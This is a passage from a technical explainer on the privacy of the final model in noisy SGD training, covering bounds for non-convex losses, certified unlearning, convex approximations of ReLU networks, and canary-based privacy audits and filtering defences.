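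If the batch is small relative to the noise, as with B = 1 and σ = 8, many runs cross the ridge in the early steps, which partly erases the trace. But the total push grows in proportion to the number of steps t, while the accumulated noise grows only in proportion to √t. After roughly (σ/B)² steps, here 64, the push outweighs the noise and runs rarely change sides again. The audited leakage therefore settles at a constant below the theoretical bound but above zero, whereas with a convex loss it would keep falling towards zero.

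The evidence for the two regimes isn't equally strong, because an audit can show that a trace survives but can't prove that part of it has gone. Cebere and colleagues checked that their ridge was in the best position for two-step runs, but a different landscape might leak more in longer runs with small batches, so they write only that hiding the iterates "may" help there. They also note that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes a large batch, so it doesn't cover the small-batch case.

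The match in the large-batch regime is also limited. With σ = 1, guessing from the side of the ridge gives a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%, which corresponds to exactly μ = 1. But at a 1% false positive rate, an observer who could tell only the side would detect Alice 2.2% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the full Gaussian curve. Cebere and colleagues extend their result to the whole curve by treating it as Gaussian, and they report negligible error in the case they plotted, which had σ = 4. Differences at low false positive rates are easy to miss in a plot of the whole curve.

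### What the counterexamples leave open

The standard ε for DP-SGD has to cover any loss, so these results rule out lowering it in general just because the trainer keeps the checkpoints secret. To prove a smaller ε for a released network, a developer has to use some property of that network's loss. Cebere and colleagues add that the levelling-off Altschuler and Talwar proved for convex losses can't hold for non-convex ones without additional constraints.

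With some constraints, the bound may still hold for non-convex losses. Altschuler and Talwar kept the parameters in a bounded region, but neither counterexample does. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proves that on a bounded region the final model's leakage can level off even for some non-convex losses. Chien and Li see no conflict with Annamalai, because their theorem requires the gradient to change continuously, and Annamalai's gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes. The slope of Cebere and colleagues' landscape also jumps at the ridge, but Cebere and colleagues say that suitable scaling can remove this jump, so a continuous gradient alone probably isn't enough to limit leakage.

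Neither construction shows that a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss behaves this way. Annamalai says it is unclear whether the result applies to natural losses, such as cross-entropy with ReLU activations, and suggests that these losses may have unknown properties that make the final model leak less. Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker can design an architecture in which one chosen record produces nearly the same gradient throughout training. Cebere and colleagues cite this result but think it unlikely that such a record could also steer the other records' gradients the way their ridge does.

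In the ridge construction, the gradients of all examples in the batch must point in the same direction at full strength, and that direction must depend on a trace of one person's record. In an ordinary network, different examples' gradients partly cancel. The ratio of batch size to noise therefore isn't enough to determine which regime a real network is in, even though the batch size of 128 and σ of 4 that Cebere and colleagues used for real image classifiers would count as a large batch on their landscape.

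The question was still open in August 2026, when Modi, Balaji and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that existing bounds may overestimate leakage when attackers can't choose gradients directly.

### Deleting a record by training on

These results also matter for *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove a record's influence from a trained model without retraining it. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a record from storage doesn't remove its influence on the model. One approach is to continue noisy training on the remaining records until that influence fades. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for this method for convex losses. Cebere and colleagues conclude from their small-batch result that the method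 can't provide complete deletion for non-convex models such as neural networks, since the leakage may never fall to zero.

Approximate deletion is still possible. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, shrink the trained parameters to a maximum length C₀ and then fine-tune on the remaining records, clipping each batch's gradient to length C₁ and adding noise. A step of size γ with clipped gradients can widen the gap between two runs by at most 2γC₁, whatever the shape of the loss. The gap therefore grows by a fixed amount per step at worst, and noise can cover it. They prove an (ε, δ) guarantee, for any loss, that the result is hard to distinguish from a model that never used the deleted records. For T steps, the noise variance it requires is proportional to

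(C₀ + γC₁T)²/T

This falls until T = C₀/(γC₁) and then rises. With the step size and amount of noise fixed, the guaranteed ε therefore has a minimum above zero, which is consistent with Cebere and colleagues' conclusion.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on a network with about 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with ε = 1. In the run they plotted, the noisy steps reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, but ordinary fine-tuning soon restored it. The network reached 50% accuracy after 23 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. The researchers expect the method to be harder to use on very large models, because the noise does more damage as the number of parameters grows.

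## Which extra conditions restore a bound without convexity?

Koloskova and colleagues' unlearning guarantee holds for any loss because their method limits how far apart two models can be when noisy training starts and how fast clipped steps can separate them. The same two limits also bound how much the final model of an ordinary training run leaks about its training data, but most of these bounds are far too weak to be useful for a neural network. A trainer who needs a useful guarantee for the final model does better to train a convex model, though it will usually be less accurate.

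### A bounded region

Suppose a trainer clips each gradient to length C, adds noise with standard deviation ν to every parameter at every step, and then moves the parameters back into a convex region of diameter D. (For noisy gradient descent, ν = ησ.) Just before the last step, a run with Alice's record and a run without it are at most D apart. The last gradient step moves each of them by at most ηC, so they are at most D + 2ηC apart when the last noise arrives. The final model therefore has

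μ ≤ (D + 2ηC)/ν

for any loss and any number of steps. The counterexamples escape this limit because they have no bounded region. A theorem about non-convex training is only interesting if it beats both this bound, which uses only the last step's noise, and composition.

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, improved the last-step bound by using random batches. Fix ε, and let ρ be the δ of a Gaussian test with μ = (D + 2ηC)/ν. If the batch doesn't include Alice, both runs apply the same update, and the noise multiplies the δ accumulated so far by at most ρ. If it does include her, they assume the worst about the past, which leaves a δ of ρ. When each batch includes her with probability p, one step gives

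new δ ≤ (1 − p)·ρ·(old δ) + p·ρ

Repeating this step makes δ converge to pρ/(1 − (1 − p)ρ). The proof uses neither convexity nor smoothness. Asoodeh and Diaz believed their bound was the first convergent one for a non-convex version of noisy SGD.

Their example has D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, ν = 1 and p = 0.001. In the limit, ε is about 3.7 at δ = 10⁻³, compared with about 13 if every batch includes Alice. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit is about 11. But the noise in each parameter is 50 times as large as the longest possible gradient step, so the ε from composition would take roughly 800 million steps to grow to 3.7 at δ = 10⁻³, even if each batch held only one record.

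Asoodeh and Diaz also studied a version that has no bounded region but shrinks the parameters by a fraction λ at every step, as weight decay does. Shrinking keeps the parameters within a certain distance of zero with high probability, so the previous argument nearly applies. But that distance has to allow for the noise, which has length about ν√d in d parameters. With a million parameters and λ = 0.65, a value that would erase most of what the model had learned at every step, the last step's noise would have to hide a gap of more than 500ν. They could not show that this version of the bound converges.

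### Smooth losses and small steps

Chien and Li use the noise of many steps instead of only the last one. They extend the argument behind the convex plateau, in which a hypothetical run C starts at run B's position and reaches run A's through a series of small nudges hidden by noise. If the loss is β-smooth, a gradient step multiplies the gap between two runs by at most c = 1 + ηβ. Clipping doesn't increase this factor, because limiting two vectors to the same maximum length never moves them further apart.

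As in the convex case, run C starts R steps before the end, and its nudges have to close a gap of up to D and cancel Alice's pushes of up to s = 2ηC/n per step. Now they must also remove the extra gap that each step adds by stretching. Closing the gap early, before it grows, takes less nudging overall, so the best nudges shrink by a factor of c at each step.

Chien and Li's theorem leaves the choice of R and the nudges as a minimisation problem. For full batches and a long run, it has an exact solution, apart from rounding R to a whole number:

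μ = √( (c + 1) · D · ((c − 1)D + 2s) ) / ν

With c = 1, this is the convex plateau. The term 2s comes from Alice's record and shrinks as the dataset grows, while the term (c − 1)D comes from stretching and doesn't depend on the dataset. In a large dataset, μ is about D√(c² − 1)/ν. This is smaller than the last-step bound of about D/ν only if c is below √2, so ηβ must be below 0.41.

The table applies the formula to three runs, all with ηβ = 0.1. The first uses the settings from Chien and Li's plots (five records, D = 1, C = 2, η = 0.1, ν = 1). The second is the hospital's run with the larger noise and step size (n = 10,000, D = 1, η = 1, ν = 0.02). The third uses values in the range of a small image classifier (n = 50,000, C = 1, η = 0.5, D = 10, ν = 0.001). With that noise, composition gives μ = 1 after 2,500 full-batch steps.

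| Run | Last-step bound, D/ν | Plateau if convex | Plateau if only smooth | Steps for composition to reach the last plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five records | 1 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 85 |
| Hospital | 50 | 1.41 | 23 | 5 million |
| Image classifier | 10,000 | 28 | 4,600 | 50 billion |

The theorem is vacuous for the image classifier, because a μ of 4,600 allows an observer to detect Alice with certainty. Composition gives a better guarantee for any feasible run. The assumed smoothness constant β is also optimistic, since it has to hold everywhere in the region and Chien and Li expect such constants to be large for neural networks.

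A smaller region would not make the bound useful. For the plateau to fall to μ = 3 with these values, the diameter D would have to be about 0.006. If the classifier has a million parameters, the noise added in a single step has a length of about 1, more than 150 times D, so the parameters would be almost pure noise. The last-step bound has the same problem, because both bounds compare D with the noise in one parameter, while the noise in all the parameters affects training.

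Chien and Li also relaxed smoothness to a condition called a *Hölder continuous gradient*, under which the gradient changes by at most H·zᵏ when the parameters move a distance z, for some constant H and a power k between 0 and 1. A gap of z can then grow to at most z + ηH·zᵏ in one step. Smoothness is the case k = 1, and a lower power can give a smaller H and a better bound. As k approaches 0, the condition becomes no stronger than clipping, and their bound becomes the better of composition and the last-step bound.

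To see whether a real network might satisfy the condition, they trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden neurons on the Iris flower dataset. They sampled 100 random points within a distance of 1 of each iterate and recorded the largest ratio of gradient change to zᵏ. This estimates the constant but doesn't bound it, since the ratio may be larger at points they didn't sample. They call the experiment a proof of concept and don't claim that neural networks have Hölder continuous gradients in general. They suggest that useful bounds will need separate constants for each layer, or constants that depend on how far apart the two runs are.

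### Losses that are almost convex

The factor 1 + ηβ is pessimistic for a loss that curves strongly upward and only slightly downward, because β limits both kinds of curvature. Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, measure the two separately. A loss is *m-weakly convex* if adding (m/2)‖w‖² makes it convex, which means that its downward curvature never exceeds m. Let M be the limit on upward curvature. They prove that for step sizes up to 1/(M + m), a gradient step without clipping multiplies gaps by at most

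c = √( 1 + 2ηm·(1 + m/(2(M + m))) )

The proof adds the quadratic, applies the inequality from the convex proof to the resulting convex function, and then subtracts the quadratic's contribution. c approaches 1 as m approaches 0. The two-valley loss (w² − 1)²/4 has curvature between −1 and 2 for w between −1 and 1, so m = 1 and M = 2. With η = 0.1, Kong and Ribero's factor is 1.11, close to the true maximum of 1.1, while 1 + ηβ is 1.2.

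Their main theorem needs no bounded region. It covers batches of B records in a fixed order, which is how most people train. Random sampling is awkward for very large datasets, because it requires fast access to arbitrary records and produces batches of varying size. If an epoch has ℓ batches, each use of Alice's record pushes the parameters by at most 2ηC/B, and the nudges can close this gap over the ℓ steps before the next use. Write a = 2ηC/(Bν) for the μ of one use. After E epochs, composition gives μ² = a²E, and their theorem gives

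μ² = 2a²(1 + E·F), where F = c^(2(ℓ−1)) / (1 + c² + … + c^(2(ℓ−1)))

For c = 1, F is 1/ℓ, which matches the growth rate of the convex bound that Feldman and colleagues proved. For c above 1, F approaches 1 − 1/c² for long epochs. With 40 batches, η = 0.1 and m = M = 1, F is 0.2, so after many epochs μ is about 63% of the composition value and still grows without limit. Random batches reduce μ to about 16% of the composition value, even for an observer who sees every step.

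Clipping removes the advantage, because Kong and Ribero can then prove only that a step multiplies gaps by at most √2 times the value above. The √2 remains even when m is zero, F is always at least one half, and the theorem is never better than composition. The version without the √2 applies only if every gradient is already shorter than C before clipping, which a trainer can't count on for a neural network.

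The theorem also has a variant for bounded regions, but Chien and Li point out that this variant is always weaker than the last-step bound. Another variant keeps the leakage constant over E epochs if the step size is at most 1/√E. The noise on the parameters stays fixed while the steps get smaller, so the trainer in effect adds more noise to each gradient as training gets longer.

### Other routes to a plateau

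A *dissipative* loss, such as the two-valley loss, confines the parameters without any help from the trainer, because its gradient pulls them back towards the centre whenever they are far away. *Privacy of SGD under Gaussian or Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) proves that, without clipping or a bounded region, noisy SGD on such losses is (0, δ)-differentially private, with δ of order 1/n for any number of steps. This looks like an excellent guarantee, since with ε = 0 an observer's true positive rate can exceed their false positive rate by at most δ.

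The bound may be too weak to be useful when a model has many parameters. *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities* (2025) describes a 2024 guarantee for noisy SGD without clipping in which δ is of order d^((1+α)/2)/n, where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of records, and α describes the noise (α = 2 is Gaussian). Ignoring constants, a model with a million parameters and Gaussian noise would need more than a billion records to bring δ below 1, and the bound guarantees nothing until then.

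Some trainers of very large models avoid gradients because storing one for every example takes too much memory. In *zeroth-order optimisation*, the trainer picks a random direction, evaluates each example's loss a small step either way along it from the current parameters, and moves the parameters along that line according to the difference in loss. Noise along the chosen direction is enough to hide Alice's contribution to one step, but it doesn't hide a difference between the parameters of two runs that points in another direction.

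Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, solve this by splitting the noise into one part along K random perpendicular directions and a small part across all parameters. They also allow for a small chance that a step stretches the gap more than usual, and add this chance to δ. For smooth convex losses and parameters confined to a ball, the leakage levels off, and with a comparable amount of total noise it falls as K rises, an improvement that composition doesn't capture. Their theorem also covers non-convex losses if the parameters stay in a ball of fixed radius, but the trainer then has to compute the bound numerically because it has no closed formula.

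Researchers have also reported convergent bounds for federated learning with smooth non-convex losses. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, 2024) derives one for a noisy version of federated averaging, the standard method. *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning* (Chen, Liang and Tu, 2026) derives one for devices that train over a wireless network. A guarantee for the final model doesn't cover the participants, who see the intermediate models.

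Of the last-iterate guarantees that Watkins and Arora reviewed in October 2026, only Chien and Li's dropped the convexity assumption altogether.

### Training only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression whose inputs, called features, are the outputs of the layer before it. If a trainer takes a network already trained on other data and trains only its last layer on the private records, the loss is convex in the parameters that change, so the convex theorems apply.

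The constants are also easy to find. If the trainer scales every record's features to length 1 and the task is a yes-or-no question, no gradient is longer than 1, so L = 2, and the curvature is at most ¼ plus the penalty. With η = 1 and a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex with γ = 0.001, the contraction factor is 0.999. For the image classifier's 50,000 records and the same noise on the average gradient, σ = 0.002, Bok and colleagues' formula then limits μ to 0.02 × √1999, or about 0.89, however long training lasts, compared with the 4,600 that the theorem for smooth non-convex losses gave for the whole network. At μ = 0.89, an observer with a 1% false positive rate would detect Alice at most 7.6% of the time.

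How much accuracy drops depends on the frozen features. If their original training data resembled the private task, a linear layer may be all the model needs. If it didn't, accuracy may suffer because the trainer cannot adapt the frozen layers. Romijnders and Koskela (2024), in *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy*, report that they left pretrained convolutional layers out of their CIFAR-10 experiments because, with those layers, private logistic regression did about as well as a private ReLU network. The guarantee covers only the layer that the trainer fits, so the frozen layers may leak Alice's record if it was also in their training data.

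### A convex stand-in for a ReLU network

Romijnders and Koskela looked for a convex model that could replace a small network trained from scratch. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. Training changes which inputs turn it on, and this is a large part of why the loss is non-convex. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that a convex problem containing every possible on–off pattern of the training data has the same minimum as the network, if the hidden layer is wide enough. But real datasets have far too many patterns to list, and the convex problem's constraints depend on the private data.

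Romijnders and Koskela therefore approximate it:

1. Draw P random vectors u₁, …, u_P before looking at the data.
2. For each input x, let switch i be on if uᵢ·x ≥ 0.
3. Predict with the sum of vᵢ·x over the switches that are on, and train only the vectors vᵢ.
4. Drop the constraints and add a squared penalty on the vᵢ.

The switches never change, so the prediction is linear in the trained parameters and the loss is strongly convex. Clipping can destroy convexity in general, but for linear models of this kind the clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex loss. Bok and colleagues' final-model bound therefore applies when the trainer uses batches in a fixed order.

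Romijnders and Koskela used batches of 1,000 and trained for 400 epochs. At the higher of two noise levels, DP-SGD with random batches has ε = 1.33 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With the same noise and 60,000 records, the final-model formula gives about 1.4 with almost no penalty. The bound improves as the product of the step size and the penalty strength grows. At a product of 10⁻⁴, ε is about 1.2, and they found only a slight loss of accuracy. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, ε falls to about 0.95, but the penalty affected performance considerably.

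The table compares test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.33, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Training and guarantee | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU network | DP-SGD, composition | 42.5% |
| Convex approximation | DP-SGD, composition | 41.5% |
| Convex approximation | Fixed batch order, final model only | 41.0% |

The convex model with the final-model guarantee is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU network. On MNIST, however, both convex versions did better than the network, and on both datasets they clearly beat ordinary logistic regression. The main benefit of the final-model bound in this comparison is the convenience of fixed-size batches. With random sampling, batch sizes vary, so a trainer whose hardware fits 256 records has to aim for about 230 per batch and loses about 11% of the throughput.

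A two-layer network on raw pixels is a weak baseline for images, though. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues' network reached 79%, at a looser ε of 8. Romijnders and Koskela list convex versions of deeper networks, including convolutional ones, as future work.

The guarantee behind the 41.0% also assumes that the step size is small compared with the inverse of the smoothness constant, a condition they did not enforce in the main experiments. Their upper bound on this constant grows in proportion to both P and the squared length of the input. In an appendix, they report experiments in which they scaled the features so that the condition always holds.

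## What do privacy audits of noisily trained networks show?

For ordinary neural networks, nobody has proved a useful bound on the final model's leakage below the composition bound, so the remaining evidence comes from audits of finished models. For classifiers with a proved ε of 8 or 10, auditors who plant a single odd input usually measure an ε between 0 and about 3.5. Auditors who also control the gradients or the starting parameters measure values much closer to the proved ε.

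### Auditing a finished model

The auditor trains many models with a canary and equally many without, then records each finished model's loss on the canary. This loss tends to be lower if the model trained on the canary, so the auditor guesses "in" for every model whose loss is below a cut-off. The auditor then counts the wrong guesses in each group, replaces each group's error rate with the highest rate plausible given that count, and calculates the smallest ε that allows such rates.

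Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and the cut-off flags 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. The raw rates are 10% and 1%, which suggests an ε of ln 10, or 2.3. But with 95% confidence limits, the true rates could be as low as 8.2% with the canary and as high as 1.8% without, so the audit supports only an ε of about 1.5. Modi and colleagues point out that small counts can be very misleading. If the cut-off flags 11 models with the canary and one without, the raw estimate is 2.4 and the corrected one is zero.

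The number of models also limits what an audit can show. With 200 models of each kind, even an attack that makes no errors gives a lower bound on ε of only about 4. Most auditors therefore assume that the trade-off curve is Gaussian, calculate μ from the error rates, and convert it to ε. In the example, μ is at least 0.70, which corresponds to an ε of at least 2.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, almost twice the direct result.

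Modi and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail for a final model. Their counterexample has two steps, and the second uses Alice's record only if the noise in the first was positive. An observer who sees only the second result has to detect a shift that occurs half the time, and no Gaussian curve describes that test exactly. They also object to the common practice of choosing the cut-off that gives the highest ε on the same models used to count errors. Cebere and colleagues consider this harmless because differential privacy has to hold for every cut-off. Modi and colleagues reply that the stated confidence level no longer applies, since some cut-offs do well by luck. When they chose the cut-off on separate models, their estimates for DP-SGD often shrank by a factor of 3 to 10. Most published audits, including most of those below, use one or both shortcuts, so their figures are estimates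 rather than certified lower bounds.

### Inputs and gradients as canaries

An input canary is an example that the auditor adds to the dataset, and its gradient is computed like any other example's. A gradient canary, the kind used in audits with access to every step, is a vector of length C that the auditor adds directly to the batch's gradient sum.

The proof for DP-SGD covers every vector up to length C, so a gradient canary tests the proof under its own assumptions. An input canary better reflects the risk to a real person, whose record can affect training only through the gradient that the network computes from it. That gradient may be shorter than C, and it changes as the model learns. Cebere and colleagues found that, at the start of training, a mislabelled image's gradient was much smaller in a small convolutional network (ConvNet) than in a larger residual network (ResNet).

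In 2023, Nasr and colleagues audited final models with input canaries, training 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without at a proved ε of 8. They measured an ε of about 1.6 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and much lower values for a ConvNet on the same images and for a network trained on shopping records. They found no leakage for a network trained on random pixels and labels. They link the differences partly to accuracy, since the Wide ResNet was by far the most accurate.

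Their attack works well without noise. When they clipped the gradients of the Wide ResNet but added no noise, they measured an ε of 23.4 with C = 0.1 and 41.0 with C = 10. With their number of models, the highest ε they could have measured was 44.0. Clipping alone therefore gives almost no privacy, and the noise brings the measured ε down to 1.6.

### Do early steps leak more than late ones?

With a convex loss, the final model's leakage can level off during training. Nasr and colleagues looked for a similar plateau in deep networks, using input canaries and an observer who saw every update. They estimated the leakage of a typical step from the canary scores and composed it over all 2,500 steps.

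On CIFAR-10, the scores from the first 250 steps gave a higher whole-run ε than the scores from all 2,500 steps, so the later updates revealed less about the canary. There was no such decline on the random dataset. The paper leaves the cause for future work.

This decline differs from the convex plateau, where the last steps leak most. In this test the observer sees each update directly, and the early steps leak most. A plausible explanation is that the canary's gradient becomes shorter or less distinctive as the network learns. This can't happen to a gradient canary because the auditor fixes its length and direction.

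If the explanation is right, it also matters for the final model, because the canary would leave its strongest traces early in training, and later noise has the most time to cover those early traces.

### Crafted gradients in real networks

Cebere and colleagues audited final models with gradient canaries. Their auditor picks one parameter before training, and the canary is a gradient of length C that is nonzero only at that parameter. The score is the parameter's final value minus its starting value. The auditor knows the starting point, the data and the steps in which the canary appears, but sees no intermediate models.

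Each experiment used 5,000 models trained with σ = 4. The canary was inserted at every step of a 250-step run, every fifth step of a 1,250-step run, or every 25th step of a 6,250-step run. Each run therefore used it 250 times, so composition gives the same bound for all three, μ = √250/4, or about 4.

When the canary entered every step, the audit matched the bound on both CIFAR-10 networks, a ConvNet with 62,006 parameters and a ResNet with 11.2 million. The choice of parameter for the canary made no difference. If the clipped gradients of 128 images are spread evenly over the network, they add up to about 0.05C in any one parameter of the ConvNet and 0.003C in the ResNet, while the canary contributes C. The chosen parameter's final value is then nearly the sum of 250 equal updates plus noise, as it would be with a linear loss, and that sum contains all the evidence that the full-sequence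 observer has.

The third network had 68 parameters and trained on housing data in batches of 400. The same calculation gives about 2.4C for this network, so ordinary gradients obscure the canary in a typical parameter. The audit fell short of the bound when the auditor picked a parameter at random, but came close again when the auditor simulated the training in advance and chose the parameter that moved least.

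The audit was just as tight when the auditor didn't know the random starting point. It was also tight when the team trained only the last layer of a pretrained image network, AlexNet, which makes the loss convex. A record that pushes the weights in the same direction at every step of a short run can be detected even when the loss is convex.

When the canary entered less often, the audit beat the older loss-based attack by a wide margin but no longer reached the bound. It fell further short when the canary entered every 25th step than when it entered every fifth. This pattern is expected if the pushes and the noise just add up. After T steps, the final value then contains 250 pushes of length C and noise of 4C√T, which gives the values below.

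| Canary enters | Steps | μ, composition bound | μ, if pushes and noise add up | Detection at 1% false positives, bound | Detection at 1% false positives, if they add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 250 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 95% | 95% |
| Every 5th step | 1,250 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 95% | 29% |
| Every 25th step | 6,250 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 95% | 6% |

The composition bound does not count the noise added between uses of the canary as privacy protection. In principle, a canary could change the other records' gradients so that they preserve its trace, as happens on the loss landscape with a ridge that the same team designed. A canary that nudges one parameter of a real network does not have this effect.

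Ordinary training is even further from the case where the audit is tight. With batches of 128 drawn from 50,000 images, each image is used in about one step in 390.

### Treating the loss as linear

Steinke and colleagues use this arithmetic as a rule of thumb, taking their exact final-model ε for a linear loss as an estimate for a neural network. They do this because known attacks work best when the canary's gradient stays constant and the other records' gradients don't change in response to it, which is always true of a linear loss.

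They compared the estimate with audits of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and of Gemma 2, a language model that they fine-tuned on conversations. For Gemma, the canaries were tokens in the model's vocabulary that never occur in the conversations, and the auditors checked how far training had moved those tokens' embeddings.

| Model | Batch size | Composition bound ε | Linear estimate ε | Audited ε |
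|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches more than triple the bound for Gemma, but the linear estimate and the audit result barely change. The models' quality also barely changes, and the classifier's accuracy stays between 78% and 80%. Steinke and colleagues conclude that the usual advice to train privately with very large batches may be based more on the accounting than on any real gain in privacy.

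They also tested the estimate in a setting where it should be exact. The canary was a constant gradient, all other gradients were zero, and they ran the training 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without. The measured ε stayed close to the linear estimate except in very short runs. With real CIFAR-10 images in the batches, the same gradient canary did much worse, and input canaries such as mislabelled images did better. Cebere and colleagues, whose audits were tight, inserted the canary at every step of a short run, whereas here it was included in batches at random and the runs were much longer. None of these audits exceeded the linear estimate.

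Steinke and colleagues built two kinds of artificial example whose leakage exceeds the linear estimate. The first adds a quadratic penalty, and its leakage is only slightly above the estimate because the penalty shrinks both the old noise and the old trace of the canary. An extreme penalty erases the previous model at every step, leaving only one step's leakage. With random batches, the linear estimate sometimes falls as the number of steps grows, so a single step can leak more than the estimate for the whole run. They therefore compare against the highest linear estimate for any number of steps up to the actual number.

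In the second kind of example, the final model stores the history of its own training. One version uses a penalty that, at each step, moves every parameter's value one place along and multiplies it by a large constant. Later noise is then tiny by comparison, so each place shows whether a particular batch contained the canary. Another version replaces the penalty with a dataset of records whose gradients cancel fresh noise and amplify any sign that an earlier batch included the canary. With this dataset, the audited ε matched the composition bound. This version needs one parameter per training step and batches large enough that clipping doesn't interfere, and the team considers it unlikely to resemble real training.

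### Stronger attacks without crafted gradients

The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters, so an auditor may choose the worst ones. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, did this without inserting gradients or looking inside the model. At a proved ε of 10, they measured 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with training sets of 1,000 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 with the full datasets. Such starting points are artificial, but a trainer who fine-tunes a downloaded model also relies on starting parameters chosen by someone else.

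Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, improved the canary instead. They calculated how small changes to the canary images would affect the outcome of the whole training run and adjusted the images accordingly. For some private image classifiers, this more than doubled the measured lower bound. Images optimised on a small network without noise still worked on larger networks trained with DP-SGD.

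Even so, Annamalai and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey that efficient and tight audits of DP-SGD are still a long way off. They add that most of the recent work concerns an observer who plants one input and sees only the output. Audits for slightly stronger observers have received much less attention and are no tighter.

### Filtering out the canaries

Modi and colleagues changed the training instead of the attack. Their version of DP-SGD scores each record by the largest entry in its gradient and, after every epoch, permanently drops the highest-scoring records in each class. Dropping five records per class after each of 100 epochs removes 8.3% of the MNIST training images and 10% of CIFAR-10's. A mislabelled or blank image tends to score high early on, so the filter discards it before the model has learned much from it.

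Choosing which records to drop could itself leak information, but they prove that the bound stays the same. The proof requires each record's score to depend only on that record and the current model. Suppose four records score 9, 7, 5 and 3, Alice's scores 9, and the filter drops the highest-scoring record. With her record in the dataset, 7, 5 and 3 remain. Without it, the filter drops the 7 instead, and 5 and 3 remain. The remaining datasets still differ by only one record, the one that scores 7, so every later step has the same sensitivity as before and composition gives the same ε.

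The table shows audits of convolutional networks with a proved ε of 10, based on 200 models with the canary and 200 without.

| Canary | Dataset | Audited ε, no filter | Audited ε, filter | Test accuracy, no filter | Test accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the classifier | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Image altered to fool the classifier | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.8% |
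| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.9% |

The filter didn't help everywhere. In three other settings the audited ε rose slightly, which the team thinks may be sampling error. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at a proved ε of 10.

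They also tried to design an image that would get past the filter. The best attempts survived for about 17 of the 100 epochs on average, and the audit of the longest-surviving one gave zero with the filter on. They judged each candidate by its loss under the untrained model, because differentiating through the whole noisy run was impractical, so a better search might succeed.

Gradient canaries did defeat the filter. When the team planted 500 of them just below its threshold, the measured ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another test, two groups of gradient canaries cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group, which raised the measured ε from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures measure how well hundreds of canaries can be detected together, so they don't contradict a bound of 10 for one record.

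The filter also removes unusual people's records more often. In a test on a version of MNIST where colour marks a majority and a minority within each class, it dropped 3–4% of minority images and about 1% of the others when the minority was 25%. When the minority was 0.5%, it dropped every minority image. But minority records were also more exposed without the filter. A canary from the 25% minority then had an audited ε of 1.145, compared with 0.043 for one from the majority.

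### Weak attacks or low leakage?

Several results suggest that weak attacks explain the gap between the audits and the bound. On the networks where the loss-based audit fell well short, the gradient canary of Cebere and colleagues reached the bound exactly, so for a record used at every step the whole gap came from the attack. Better starting parameters and better images have also raised the measured ε without a change to the proof. The filtering results are a reason to be cautious about low audit results in general. The filter brings the measured ε close to zero, but its proved ε is still 10, and Modi and colleagues accept that the true leakage may be lower than the theory predicts or that auditors may need new tests.

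Other results suggest that leakage is lower. The gradient canary's advantage shrank when other training steps separated its uses, roughly as expected if later noise hides its trace. The only known ways to prevent this use artificial losses, penalties or datasets. The bound also rises steeply as batches get smaller, but the leakage that Steinke and colleagues detected did not rise with it in any of their audits.

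In Steinke and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run with batches of 256, the linear estimate of 6.7 roughly divides the gap between the bound of 14 and the audit result of 1.6. The drop from 14 to 6.7 is the benefit of hiding the iterates if the network behaves as though its loss were linear. This benefit is probably real, though nobody has proved it for neural networks.

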